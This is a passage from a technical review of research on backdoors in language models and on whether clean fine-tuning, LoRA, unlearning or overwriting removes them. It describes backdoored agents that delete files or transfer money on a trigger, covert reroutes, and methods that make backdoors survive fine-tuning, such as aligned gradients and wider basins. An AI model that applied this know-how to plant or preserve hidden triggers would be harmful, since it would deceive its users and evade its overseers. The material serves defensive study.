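Cui and colleagues report a similar mismatch. They measured the cosine similarity between the clean and backdoor gradients, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). It was 0.20 for their plain backdoor, which fine-tuning on clean film reviews weakened, and 0.60 for their aligned backdoor, which survived the same training intact. They describe the plain backdoor's gradients as conflicting, but 0.20 is positive, so the one-step formula predicts that clean training would slightly strengthen the backdoor. The comparison is imperfect because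 they computed the gradients with respect to the final layer's representations instead of the model's weights. Two backdoors are also too few to show that the cosine caused the difference in survival.

Gradients change as the weights move, which is one reason the prediction can fail. The next term in the calculation depends on the curvature of the backdoor loss, written as a matrix H. If the clean gradient stayed the same for n steps, the loss would be about

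L_b(θ) − nη (g_b · g_c) + ½ (nη)² g_cᵀ H g_c

The first-order term grows linearly with the number of steps, but the curvature term grows quadratically. The next table continues the two-weight example with a curvature of 10 in every direction.

| Clean steps | Conflicting | Orthogonal | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 3.45 | 2.55 | 1.35 |

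The aligned training strengthens the backdoor for eight steps, but that gain is gone by step 16, and further training damages the backdoor. Real clean gradients usually shrink as the model learns the task, so the weights may stop moving before the damage occurs. The effect on the backdoor therefore depends on how far the weights move as well as their initial direction.

Cui and colleagues give an upper bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning and conclude that the loss cannot rise if the gradients are perfectly aligned. By their formula, this holds only if the weights move a short enough distance, because the bound includes a curvature term that eventually outgrows the benefit of alignment.

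A second difficulty is that a well-learned backdoor starts with almost no gradient. The 7-billion-parameter coding agent had a backdoor loss of about 0.00002 before clean training. Afterward, it failed to produce the expected text on 80 of 100 triggered prompts. Each failure means that at least one target token had a probability of at most one half, which gives a loss of at least 0.69. The average loss must therefore have risen to at least about 0.55.

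With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a compatibility of −0.079, 3,000 plain gradient steps would raise the backdoor loss by 0.012 times the length of its gradient. To account for the forgetting, that length would have to stay at about 47, but the gradient of a loss so close to zero is normally tiny. Most of the forgetting must therefore come from changes in the gradients during fine-tuning, which a measurement at release doesn't capture.

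The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but people usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a close relative, which rescales the step for each weight. This can reverse the prediction. Suppose the backdoor gradient is still (1, 2) and the clean gradient is (3, −1). Their inner product is 3 − 2 = 1, so a plain gradient step strengthens the backdoor. Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, as though the clean gradient were (1, −1). The inner product becomes 1 − 2 = −1, so the step weakens the backdoor.

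Kurita and colleagues' experiments fit these objections. They designed RIPPLe to avoid negative inner products at release, yet faster training halved its LFR even when the attacker had used the user's own dataset. Avoiding conflict at the starting point evidently didn't protect the backdoor after larger updates.

### A narrow region of low loss

If the backdoor gradient is nearly zero at release, the shape of the loss around that point matters more than its slope. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, studied this shape in three models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters by moving the weights of backdoored models in two perpendicular directions and measuring the backdoor loss at each point. Ordinary poisoning often left the model in what they call a narrow and sharp basin, a small region where the backdoor works, surrounded by steeply rising loss. A modest drift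 in the weights during clean fine-tuning was enough to leave it.

A one-dimensional example gives a sense of scale. Near the bottom of a basin with curvature κ, moving the weights a distance d raises the loss by about ½κd². The loss reaches 0.69, where a one-token target has a probability of one half, at

d = √(2 × 0.69 / κ)

The backdoor tolerates a movement of 1.18 when the curvature is 1, but only 0.12 when the curvature is 100. The same fine-tuning run could therefore erase one backdoor and spare another, even if both had an ASR of 100 percent and a gradient of zero at release.

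*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* planted backdoors in general instruction data and then fine-tuned the models on film-review sentiment, mathematics or another set of instructions. It reports that backdoors trained to sit in wider, smoother basins kept high ASRs on all three tasks. This is stronger evidence than the maps alone, because changing the width also changed survival. *Flatness aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) had already used the same idea to make backdoors in image classifiers more durable.

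Basin width may partly reflect the backdoor strength measured in the coding agents. For an ordinary binary classifier, the curvature of the loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the probability p of the target approaches 1. Strengthening a backdoor can therefore flatten the loss around it. No published study appears to have measured strength, compatibility and basin width in the same models, so it is unclear whether they are three separate causes.

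The direction of drift still matters in this account. Zhao and colleagues' conference slides describe backdoors as usually concentrated in a small, highly sensitive part of the space of possible weight changes. If 1,000 directions out of a billion mattered, the component of a random movement in those directions would be only about a thousandth of its total length. Random drift would therefore rarely erase such a backdoor, and clean training would have to move the weights disproportionately in the sensitive directions to do so.

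*Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* finds a similar contrast for models' ordinary abilities. Larger models tolerate bigger random changes to their weights, but changes in the worst directions sharply reduce their performance. The paper argues that pre-training creates a broad basin for basic capabilities, and that ordinary fine-tuning should preserve earlier abilities if it stays inside that basin. A backdoor with a narrower basin than the skill it depends on could then disappear while clean accuracy hardly changes, as happened to several of the sentiment backdoors.

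The basin account may also help explain why the planting method matters so much. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, survival depended on the optimizer and on whether the attacker trained the model on written-out reasoning. The reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less robust, whereas *Sleeper Agents* originally found the opposite. Different methods could leave a model with the same behaviour but in basins of different widths. This is only a possible explanation, since the post doesn't report basin widths.

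### Why backdoors might fail in distant domains

None of this yet explains what happens when the user's data are very different from the attacker's. A backdoor could fail in that case for at least five reasons, two of which don't involve forgetting.

If the user replaces the classifier's output layer, the target label may no longer exist. The attacker then loses control of the predicted label even if the backdoored weights don't change. This doesn't apply to text generators, which can still write the old target output.

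The trigger may also never have worked well in the new context, as with Boisvert and colleagues' smaller customer-service agent on airline tasks. Measuring how well the trigger works there before the user's training would show how much of a later failure was already present.

Gradient conflict does involve forgetting, and it could occur even in a distant domain if the new task discourages the target output. For example, mathematics data train a model to answer every question, which may make it less likely to write "sorry, I cannot answer that." But the direct evidence on gradients comes from close domains. Cui and colleagues compared gradients on the same film-review dataset, and the coding-agent sweeps used software repairs both to plant the backdoor and for clean training.

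Representation drift is harder to test separately because the same weight change can both alter the model's internal vectors and conflict with the backdoor. The basin experiments support it in a broad sense, since they planted backdoors with general instructions and then fine-tuned on tasks that included mathematics and sentiment. To know whether drift caused a backdoor to fail, researchers would need to track the vectors for triggered inputs during fine-tuning and check whether restoring the old vectors also restores the backdoor.

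A backdoor may instead fade because the model has lost the original skill. This explanation fits Cui and colleagues' aligned backdoor in the larger Qwen model, where both ASR and sentiment accuracy fell after training on mathematics and code without any film reviews. It can't explain why their loss-optimized backdoor faded in two other models, which could still label film reviews accurately.

### Why a distant task might do less damage

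A good argument also supports the opposite prediction. Two random directions in a billion dimensions are almost exactly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.00003. If a distant task used mostly different weights, its gradient would also be nearly orthogonal to the backdoor's, and training on it should do little damage to the backdoor. The original task uses the same weights as the backdoor, so training on clean data for that task has more opportunity to conflict with it.

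In a small test of the geometry, the researchers in the coding-agent experiments replaced the correction trained to change compatibility with a random one. This hardly affected how the gradients interacted. Compatibility stayed at about 0.011 whatever the size of the random correction, while the trained corrections produced values from −0.50 to 0.78. But fine-tuning on a real task is not random. Mathematics problems and film reviews share common words and grammar, and both train the model to follow instructions, so their gradients are unlikely to be as independent as random vectors.

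Two experiments give the prediction some support. Most of the plain sentiment backdoor in the LLaMA model disappeared during training on clean film reviews, before training on mathematics began. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* partly survived training on a distant task, news classification. But neither experiment compares equal amounts of near and distant training on the same backdoor.

Cui and colleagues' aligned backdoor behaved in the opposite way, surviving clean film reviews intact but weakening during training on mathematics and code without replay. The film reviews may have reinforced the backdoor, while the distant tasks only moved the weights away from it. If so, training on the original task would weaken a backdoor that conflicts with that task more than distant tasks would, and the reverse would hold for an aligned backdoor. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the two kinds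 of data came one after the other and the training sets differed in size.

The effect of distance may also depend on where one tests the trigger. In the toy classifier, fine-tuning on kettle reviews leaves the backdoor working on film reviews but not on kettle reviews. Raghuram and colleagues found a similar split between SST-2 and Yelp, though the toy classifier can't explain why the backdoor collapsed on IMDb. Fine-tuning on a distant dataset could therefore help retention while reducing carry-over.

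A researcher could test this idea by measuring compatibility between one backdoor and several clean datasets, such as film reviews, kettle reviews, news and mathematics. They could then fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset until every copy's weights had moved the same distance, and test the trigger on text from both the original domain and the new one.

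## How the size and form of the update affect forgetting

People who fine-tune a model don't usually know how far its weights move, but they choose the learning rate, number of passes through the data and training method that together determine the distance. The method can strongly affect whether a backdoor survives. In one large comparison, full fine-tuning greatly weakened many backdoors, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) left nearly all of them working.

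### The same backdoors under full fine-tuning and LoRA

In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Their triggers included the string "mn" and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", and the target label for sentiment was "negative". Luong and Chen later reused these results to evaluate RoRA, their variant of LoRA. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on the downstream dataset after clean training.

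| Source → downstream | Model | "mn", full | "mn", LoRA | "mn", RoRA | Sentence, full | Sentence, LoRA | Sentence, RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → SST-2 | BERT | 77.6 | 99.7 | 7.5 | 68.2 | 100 | 10.5 |
| | RoBERTa | 13.8 | 99.7 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 87.1 | 17.1 |
| | LLaMA | 33.7 | 100 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 100 | 11.9 |
| MR → CR | BERT | 43.2 | 92.6 | 2.7 | 27.7 | 84.2 | 1.5 |
| | RoBERTa | 46.1 | 99.9 | 7.3 | 20.3 | 98.8 | 4.8 |
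| | LLaMA | 99.6 | 100 | 4.4 | 90.2 | 100 | 10.2 |

No backdoor's success rate fell below 84 percent under LoRA. Full fine-tuning weakened the backdoors more in every case, but not reliably, since it barely weakened either backdoor in LLaMA when the user trained on CR. Neither paper reports how often a clean model gives the target label to these triggered texts, but the RoRA models mislabeled 4 to 11 percent of ordinary text, so most of the RoRA figures are about as low as one could expect.

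The RoRA columns favor the method, however, because Luong and Chen report its best result from several runs and take the other columns from the earlier paper. They also tuned RoRA's dropout rate by trying several values. At their usual value of 0.1, the "mn" backdoor in LLaMA had an ASR of 2 percent on SST-2, but at 0.05 it had 54 percent, a difference that a user couldn't see without knowing the trigger.

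Zhao and colleagues also chose different learning rates for different training methods, so the table compares the methods roughly as people use them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested prompt-tuning, P-tuning v1 and P-tuning v2, which train a small set of added vectors and leave the original weights unchanged. In RoBERTa, after the move from IMDb to SST-2, the ASR averaged over three triggers was 59 percent with P-tuning v2 and 90 percent with v1. They attribute the difference to v2's larger number of trainable parameters. In BERT, the averages were 92 percent with v2 and 96 percent with v1, so training more parameters didn't always lower the ASR much.

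The third pair of datasets changes the task from sentiment classification in SST-2 to judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable in CoLA. With both triggers, the ASR was at least 98 percent in all three models, even after full fine-tuning. These rates may overstate how well the backdoor carries over to a new task, because the target was always label 0, which in CoLA means "unacceptable", and putting "mn" into a grammatical sentence makes it ungrammatical. A clean classifier might therefore give the target label too.

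RoRA provides a partial check on whether the CoLA result comes from the backdoor or from grammar. It lowered the ASR for "mn" to about 5 percent in BERT and RoBERTa, so a classifier can do well on CoLA and still ignore "mn". The ASR for the sentence trigger stayed at 60 and 75 percent. Without the clean model's rate, it is hard to say how much the backdoor and grammar each contribute.

### A threshold for the size of the update

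The usual explanation for LoRA's weakness is that its correction has low rank and so can't express enough changes. Luong and Chen argue that the bigger problem is size. LoRA produces the weights

W′ = W + s ΔW

where W is the original matrix, ΔW is the trained correction and s is a scaling factor that the user sets.

Their argument compares the largest singular values of the two matrices. A matrix turns one vector into another, and its largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length. If that value is 20, a vector of length 1 becomes a vector of length at most 20.

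For an input containing the trigger, the correct label beats the target label if

s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_W / σ_Δ)

Here σ_W and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W and ΔW. The backdoor strength ρ_bd measures how hard the original weights push a triggered input towards the target label, as a fraction of the hardest push possible for a matrix of that size. The net clean alignment ρ_eff is how hard the update pushes an ordinary input towards its correct label, again as a fraction, minus the most that adding the trigger could change that push.

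Suppose the backdoor strength and the net alignment are both 0.3, and the singular values are 20 and 1. The threshold is

(0.3 / 0.3) × (20 / 1) = 20

The original weights' push towards the target is 0.3 × 20 = 6. The update pushes back with at least 0.3 × 1 × s, which reaches 6 when s is 20. Luong and Chen's LoRA settings give an s of 2 for BERT and RoBERTa and 1 for LLaMA, so with these invented numbers the guaranteed opposing push would be only 0.6 or 0.3. Raising the update's singular value from 1 to 4 would lower the threshold for s to 5. With the singular value still at 1, reducing the net alignment from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the threshold to 60.

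The proof covers a linear classifier, which is a single matrix. A language model has many matrices with nonlinear steps between them, so comparing singular values layer by layer is suggestive at best. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. An update below the threshold may still defeat the backdoor, because it may change the output for a given input by more than the guaranteed minimum.

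The published proof also mistakenly uses ρ_bd, a lower bound on the backdoor's strength, as an upper bound. Suppose ρ_bd is 0.3 but the true strength for some review is 0.6. The assumption holds, and the formula still gives a threshold of 20. But at s = 21, the backdoor pushes with a force of 12, and the update may push back with only 6.3. Redefining ρ_bd as the highest strength on any triggered input easily fixes this. That value can't exceed 1, so a finite threshold still exists whenever the net alignment is positive.

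The condition considers only inputs outside the target class. If the target is "negative", an update that pushes every review towards "positive" would satisfy the condition but ruin the classifier.

### Does size explain LoRA's failure?

The best evidence for the threshold comes from a test on LLaMA. Luong and Chen trained an ordinary LoRA correction on SST-2 and then multiplied it by larger and larger factors, which changed the size of the update but not its direction. The ASR stayed near its maximum for small and moderate factors, then dropped sharply, as the theory predicts. At a factor of 128, clean accuracy fell too.

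They also measured singular values in BERT and RoBERTa. In every layer shown, the LoRA corrections had far smaller singular values than the original weights. They didn't make this comparison for full fine-tuning, which may also change each matrix by only a small amount relative to its original size. If its updates are no larger than LoRA's, size can't explain why full fine-tuning removes more of the backdoor.

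RoRA makes three changes to LoRA. During training, it randomly switches off a fraction of the original weights, so the low-rank update has to learn more of the task. It also penalizes updates that overlap with the main directions of the original weights, which may include the trigger's direction. After training, it enlarges the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the original weight matrix.

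The first change alone produces much of the forgetting. On SST-2, with no enlargement afterwards, it reduced the ASR for "mn" from 99.7 to 10.3 percent in RoBERTa and from 100 to 23 percent in LLaMA. For the sentence trigger, it reduced the ASR from 100 to 12.8 percent in LLaMA but only from 87.1 to 65.7 percent in RoBERTa. The penalty alone was much less reliable and left the sentence trigger's ASR above 93 percent in both models.

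When training ends, RoRA switches all the original weights back on, including any the attacker changed, so it outweighs the backdoor without deleting it.

These results show that a low-rank correction can defeat a backdoor, but not that rank is unimportant in ordinary LoRA, because Luong and Chen varied the rank only for RoRA. They also set the scaling factor to a fixed number divided by the rank, so raising the rank shrank the factor used in training. Repeating the test with ordinary LoRA and a constant scaling factor would be more informative.

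### When the user's data leave little to learn

Luong and Chen use the threshold to explain why a backdoor might survive when the user's data leave little to learn. Their BERT model poisoned with MR already scored 86 percent on CR. They argue that LoRA therefore made only small adjustments, which were less likely to reach the threshold. If they are right, a backdoor is more likely to survive fine-tuning on a similar domain, but the gradient-conflict argument implies that training on similar text is more likely to disturb the backdoor's rule.

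Zhao and colleagues planted each backdoor twice, once with a related dataset and once with the user's own, which allows a rough test. In the second case, the model has almost nothing left to learn from fine-tuning. The table gives the average ASR after full fine-tuning across three models and three triggers, the third of which was a sentence structure.

| Downstream dataset | Planted with a neighbouring dataset | Planted with the user's own dataset |
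|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 43% | 66% |
| CR | 66% | 78% |

The backdoor planted with the user's own data had the higher ASR in 15 of the 18 comparisons. In one large exception, the "mn" backdoor in BERT on SST-2 had an ASR of 46 percent when planted with SST-2 and 78 percent when planted with IMDb.

The averages favour Luong and Chen's idea, but they may also reflect a difference that existed before fine-tuning, since a backdoor planted with text like the user's probably works better on that text from the start. Zhao and colleagues report that every backdoor had an ASR above 95 percent when they planted it, but they don't say which text they tested it on. The comparison therefore can't separate forgetting from how well each backdoor first worked on the user's text.

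Luong and Chen's LLaMA results seem to conflict with the idea that a model forgets more when it has more to learn. After poisoning with IMDb, their LLaMA model labeled only 51 percent of SST-2 sentences correctly, which is about chance. LoRA training raised the accuracy of a LLaMA model poisoned in the same way to 96 percent, but its "mn" backdoor still had an ASR of 100 percent. However, the model may have had less to learn than the 51 percent accuracy suggests, since a model that labels nearly every short sentence "positive" also scores about 50 percent, and a small shift in its cut-off could fix that.

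Fine-tuning on data from a close domain can also erase a backdoor, as Cui and colleagues found with their plain backdoor. A close domain probably protects a backdoor only if the update stays small, and a user who trains with a high learning rate or for a long time can change the weights a lot even on familiar text. Replay and freezing part of the model kept their aligned backdoor intact, perhaps by keeping the weights closer to where the attacker left them.

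### Learning rate and number of steps

The oldest theory of how training settings affect forgetting comes from image classifiers. In the paper that defined survivability, Li and colleagues considered a model trained on a mixture in which a share α of the data is poisoned, then fine-tuned on clean data. They bound the number of steps needed to bring the weights within a distance ε of the best clean model by

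α γ_p / (ε (α σ_p + (1 − α) σ_b))

Here σ_p and σ_b are the lowest curvatures of the backdoor loss and the clean loss (they aren't singular values). γ_p limits how quickly the slope of the backdoor loss can change. If α is 0.1, γ_p is 10 and both curvatures are 1, reaching a distance of 0.01 takes up to 100 steps, and reaching 0.005 takes up to 200. Doubling the poisoned share also doubles the maximum number of steps.

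The result assumes that each loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, so clean training always leads to the best clean model, wherever it starts. The loss of a real network has many low points, and the backdoor may still work at some of them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that enough clean training will remove a backdoor from a language model. It also covers only clean data from the original domain.

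The experiments agreed with the theory on the learning rate but not on the amount of poison. More poison made backdoors last longer up to a point, but adding more beyond that made them last for fewer rounds, until they lasted for none.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers of handwritten digits and of small colour photographs, changing the images slightly before each round, for example by rotating the digits another 4 degrees. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 cut survival to zero rounds for all three kinds of backdoor they tried. After 15 rounds, the higher rate also left accuracy at 91 percent instead of 99 on the digits and 60 percent instead of 92 on the photographs.

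Most of that damage was avoidable, since accuracy stayed at 99 and 91 percent when the learning rate rose to 0.5 and then fell back to zero within each round. Most backdoors didn't survive even one round of this schedule. Going from 5 to 20 passes through the data in each round had a limited effect. This doesn't prove that the learning rate matters more than the number of steps, because the learning rate increased a hundredfold and the number of steps only fourfold.

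Larger changes in the images between rounds made the classifiers forget faster. This is fairly direct evidence that domain shift speeds up forgetting, but it may not carry over to text. The classifiers were trained by ordinary gradient descent with momentum, so the larger errors on unfamiliar images also led to larger weight updates. In language models, Adam largely evens out such differences. Li and colleagues also measured the backdoor's success on the changed images, where the trigger may have worked less well from the start.

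*When the World Lies* (2026) shows why a study of learning rates needs a clean model for comparison. The paper studies world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. It fine-tunes a poisoned and a clean world model on clean data, then uses each to train a new controller and measures the controller's total reward.

| Learning rate | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger |
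|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 | 955 |
| 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 | 846 |
| 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 | 121 |

At the highest rate, the trigger no longer hurt the controller, so the backdoor seems to be gone, but the same training badly damaged the clean model. With less clean data, the highest rate left both models with rewards of about 50, and triggered and ordinary runs scored alike because neither controller could do the task. After the full-data run, the poisoned model unexpectedly performed much better than the clean one, possibly because individual training runs differ.

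There is less evidence from language models. Faster training weakened sentiment backdoors in BERT. Zhao and colleagues varied several settings of LoRA and other methods that train few parameters, and concluded that only the learning rate affected the ASR much. Huang and colleagues tried several learning rates with both LoRA and full-weight training on an 8-billion-parameter agent, but they measured how well the agent learned backdoors rather than how much it forgot them.

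*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* likewise varied the learning rate only when planting the backdoor. The ASR fell slowly in one of its tests of continued clean pre-training, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model was at the end of its schedule, where the learning rate is lowest. A higher rate might have erased the backdoor sooner.

In the same study, a very small update was enough to nearly remove the German backdoor from that model. It consisted of 250 steps of training on English answers at a learning rate of 0.00001. Multiplying the steps by the learning rate gives 0.0025, about a sixtieth of the figure for the coding agents, which kept part of their backdoor. The ratio is only a rough guide because the models and backdoors differ. But the English answers directly opposed the target output, and in Luong and Chen's terms, an update with such high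 clean alignment doesn't need to be large.

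## Whether a silent backdoor is gone

An ASR of zero doesn't prove that clean training has removed a backdoor. One of Cui and colleagues' backdoors almost stopped working and then partly recovered during further clean training. If that recovery was real, part of the backdoor had stayed in the weights.

A test can miss a backdoor if the model detects the trigger without acting on it, or responds in a way the test doesn't count. The trigger may also work only in text the test left out. For example, Raghuram and colleagues' backdoor faded on Yelp reviews but not on SST-2.

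*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with the broad misbehaviour that models can pick up from fine-tuning on narrow data. Three ways of suppressing it appeared to work in standard evaluations, but the models still misbehaved when the context resembled the original training data. This is a good reason to include text like the source dataset in any test for a text backdoor.

### Training a second backdoor over the first

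A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train against it directly. One proposed remedy is to plant a second backdoor, B, with a known trigger, and then make the model unlearn it, hoping that the unknown backdoor, A, disappears too. Huang and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter agent that used simulated files, email and bank accounts. The triggers were a location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal style. The harmful actions included deleting files and transferring money. B's trigger and action always differed from A's.

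| Outcome for A after training in B | Runs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted | 19 |
| Partial | 10 |
| Persistent | 15 |
| B failed to install | 15 |
| Total | 115 |

This step erased the original backdoor in about 56 percent of the 100 runs in which B worked. The abstract gives this figure as "across 115 experiments", but the same count would be 49 percent of all 115. Leaving out the other 15 runs makes sense, because a run in which B never worked is little evidence of what B does to A.

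However, some of the 56 backdoors remained. Huang and colleagues sorted the runs by summary rates, then found what they call covert reroutes in the recorded actions. In these runs, the agent no longer announced A's trigger but still carried out B's action when the trigger appeared. They don't say how many such cases there were.

The 19 rerouted backdoors are also a mixed group. A's trigger caused B's action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 runs, although the paper describes rerouting as a takeover. In the nine runs where A and B had different kinds of trigger, the median rate of B's action was zero. At least five agents therefore announced A's trigger but almost never took either harmful action.

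Those five are the clearest cases of detection without action, because A and B had different announcements and training in B shouldn't have reinforced A's. Backdoors with the same kind of trigger shared an announcement, such as "Language trigger detected!" Huang and colleagues suggest that B overwrote the link between the shared announcement and A's action, which may explain why A never persisted when B had the same kind of trigger. A real attacker's backdoor would be unlikely to share a phrase with the defender's, so this pattern may not hold outside the experiment.

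The examples used to plant A also seemed to matter. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had kept ASRs of 54 to 77 percent and planted them again with examples generated by a different model. The new versions also started with ASRs of 100 percent, but training in B erased four of the five. However, they had picked the five strongest survivors from one set of tasks, so some would probably have done worse in a second run even with the original examples.

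Planting two to four backdoors together made them harder to remove. A later backdoor erased the earlier ones in 28 of 78 cases (36 percent).

None of this directly measures the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues don't report a control run in which the agent trained for just as long on clean data, so the extra training, rather than B, may have caused some of the 56 erasures.

### Unlearning the second backdoor

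In the last step, Huang and colleagues trained the agents on examples that contained B's trigger but no harmful action. In one version, the agent completed the user's task. In the other, it announced the trigger and declined the harmful action before completing the task.

B's ASR fell to zero in 37 of 40 runs and to 1 or 2 percent in the other three. A's ASR ended below 5 percent in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and 14 of 18 with the second. Runs where A was no longer persistent before the unlearning began were overrepresented, so these counts overstate how many backdoors the last step removed.

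The researchers checked three agents after the second version, and in all three the recognition rate for B's trigger stayed at 100 percent while the harmful action stopped. But the training examples had taught these agents to keep announcing the trigger, so the result doesn't show that recognition persists without such training. The agents that kept announcing A's trigger after training in an unrelated B are better evidence for that.

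Unlearning also spread between backdoors that the researchers had planted together. When they unlearned one directly, 52 of the 60 measurements on the others were below 5 percent. The internet-address trigger was the main exception. In one agent, unlearning it left a French-language trigger for transferring money at 100 percent.

### Removing one backdoor and losing others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found the same kind of spread and included the clean-training control that the agent experiments lacked. They tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each model was meant to have eight backdoors, though some models failed to learn some of them. Each backdoor had one effect on the output, which was to make it French, German, positive, negative, upper case or lower case, or to produce "MY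 NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Every planted trigger was a string of three uncommon words.

To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text, inserting that backdoor's trigger into 1 percent of the documents and leaving the normal continuation in place. The control model was trained the same way without triggers, and its backdoors kept their ASRs. Those 20 steps covered about 84 million tokens, but the number of steps times the learning rate was only 0.0006, compared with 0.15 for the coding agents that lost most of their backdoor. Training on a large amount of clean text can therefore leave backdoors intact if it updates the model only a few times.

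In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing "MY NAME IS BOB" hardly affected it. The two fixed sentences were the most resistant. Their ASRs stayed near 100 percent when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. In the larger Gaperon model, whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pre-training, removing either language backdoor also removed the other and affected the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later.

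To explain which removals spread, they compared how much each one changed the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for a given text. For each attention head and feed-forward block (the two main parts of a layer), they measured the average cosine distance between the activations before and after the removal, on text ending in a trigger. If dₖ(i) is that distance for part k after removal i, the Cross Activation Shift Distance between removals i and j is

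CASD = sum over all parts k of |dₖ(i) − dₖ(j)|

Suppose a model has three parts, and removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 on text with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.03 on the same text, the CASD is 0.05 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.06. A removal that changes them by only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 has a CASD of 0.38, and we would expect the French backdoor to keep working.

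In most of the measurements, a backdoor's ASR stayed high until the CASD fell to a certain level, then dropped steeply. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when they always rise and fall together, was about 0.7 in the Gaperon models and above 0.9 in three of the other four.

The correlation is weaker evidence about the cause than it looks. Many of the points are successive steps of the same training run, so they aren't independent. The suppression could also produce the low CASD, because once the trigger no longer moves a model toward writing French, its activations will probably resemble those of any other model with the same suppression, whatever changed inside it. And CASD compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals that pushed the activations in opposite directions could have a CASD of zero.

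Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the triggers' shared form may explain part of the spread, because the model may have learned to ignore odd three-word strings. When they replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing that backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. One pair of backdoors isn't enough to determine how much the spread depends on similar triggers.

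### Traces in the middle layers

A model that behaves normally may still have traces of the trigger in its activations. Huang and colleagues looked for them with J-lens, a method that estimates which next words the activations at each layer make more likely. They examined an agent whose original backdoor transferred money when the user connected from certain internet addresses. After they planted and unlearned a second backdoor, the agent behaved normally even with the original trigger. Words for the normal reply dominated the final layers, but some words related to the backdoor were still among the ten strongest.

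The traces are hard to interpret because the original backdoored agent also had them when the trigger was absent. On a harmless address, words related to the trigger stayed prominent until the last layer, where the normal reply overtook them. Huang and colleagues don't show the repaired agent on a harmless address, so the leftover words may not be a response to the trigger. They also calibrated the lens on 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and unlearning data, whereas the original method used about 1,000 ordinary texts. This could make backdoor-related words more likely to appear.

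Even a trace that depends on the trigger may have no effect on behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this on the working French and German backdoors in two Gaperon models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active after the trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary text. They then switched those features off to see whether the backdoor stopped, and added them to ordinary English prompts to see whether the model changed language.

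In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features in the attention and feed-forward parts of layer 15 detected the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off hardly affected the backdoor, and adding them almost never produced French. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, had much larger effects. In one case, switching them off cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82 to 3 percent, and adding one of them made the model continue 89 percent of ordinary English prompts in French.

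Switching off features at the same layer cut the German backdoor's success from 92 percent to zero, but adding them produced no German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little German for one feature to make it write German. In the last layer, the features that best matched the French trigger seemed only to reflect that the model was already about to write French, and switching them off didn't reduce the French.

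The leftover words in the repaired agent could be any of these. To find out which, a researcher would have to strengthen the corresponding activations and see whether the money transfer came back. If it didn't, the trace might be harmless, or it might be one part of a mechanism whose other parts were gone. Antoun and colleagues tested backdoors that still worked, so it is also unknown which kinds of feature clean training removes first.

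### Teaching the backdoor again

Another way to check for traces of the backdoor is to retrain the model on a few triggered examples. If it learns the backdoor faster than a clean model does, it probably retains some effect of the earlier backdoor training.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied several published repair methods to backdoored image classifiers, which brought the ASR close to zero. They then trained the classifiers for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. For two of the best methods, one that pruned the network and one that fine-tuned it on clean images, the ASR rose again to about 82 and 85 percent on average. It stayed low in classifiers that had never been backdoored but were given the same training.

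Attack success also stayed low in classifiers that the researchers had repaired using the true trigger and correct labels. This repair had moved the weights further from the backdoored model, which fits the basin account, in which a model near the basin's edge can easily return to it. But these classifiers had also learned to give the right answer when the trigger was present, so slow relearning could reflect this new resistance as well as the absence of any remnant of the backdoor.

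Later work on image models supports this. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that most repair methods failed this test, and a method by Min and colleagues passed it for some backdoors but not others. In models that handle both images and text, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that high ASRs returned after as few as 50 poisoned examples when the repair relied on pruning.

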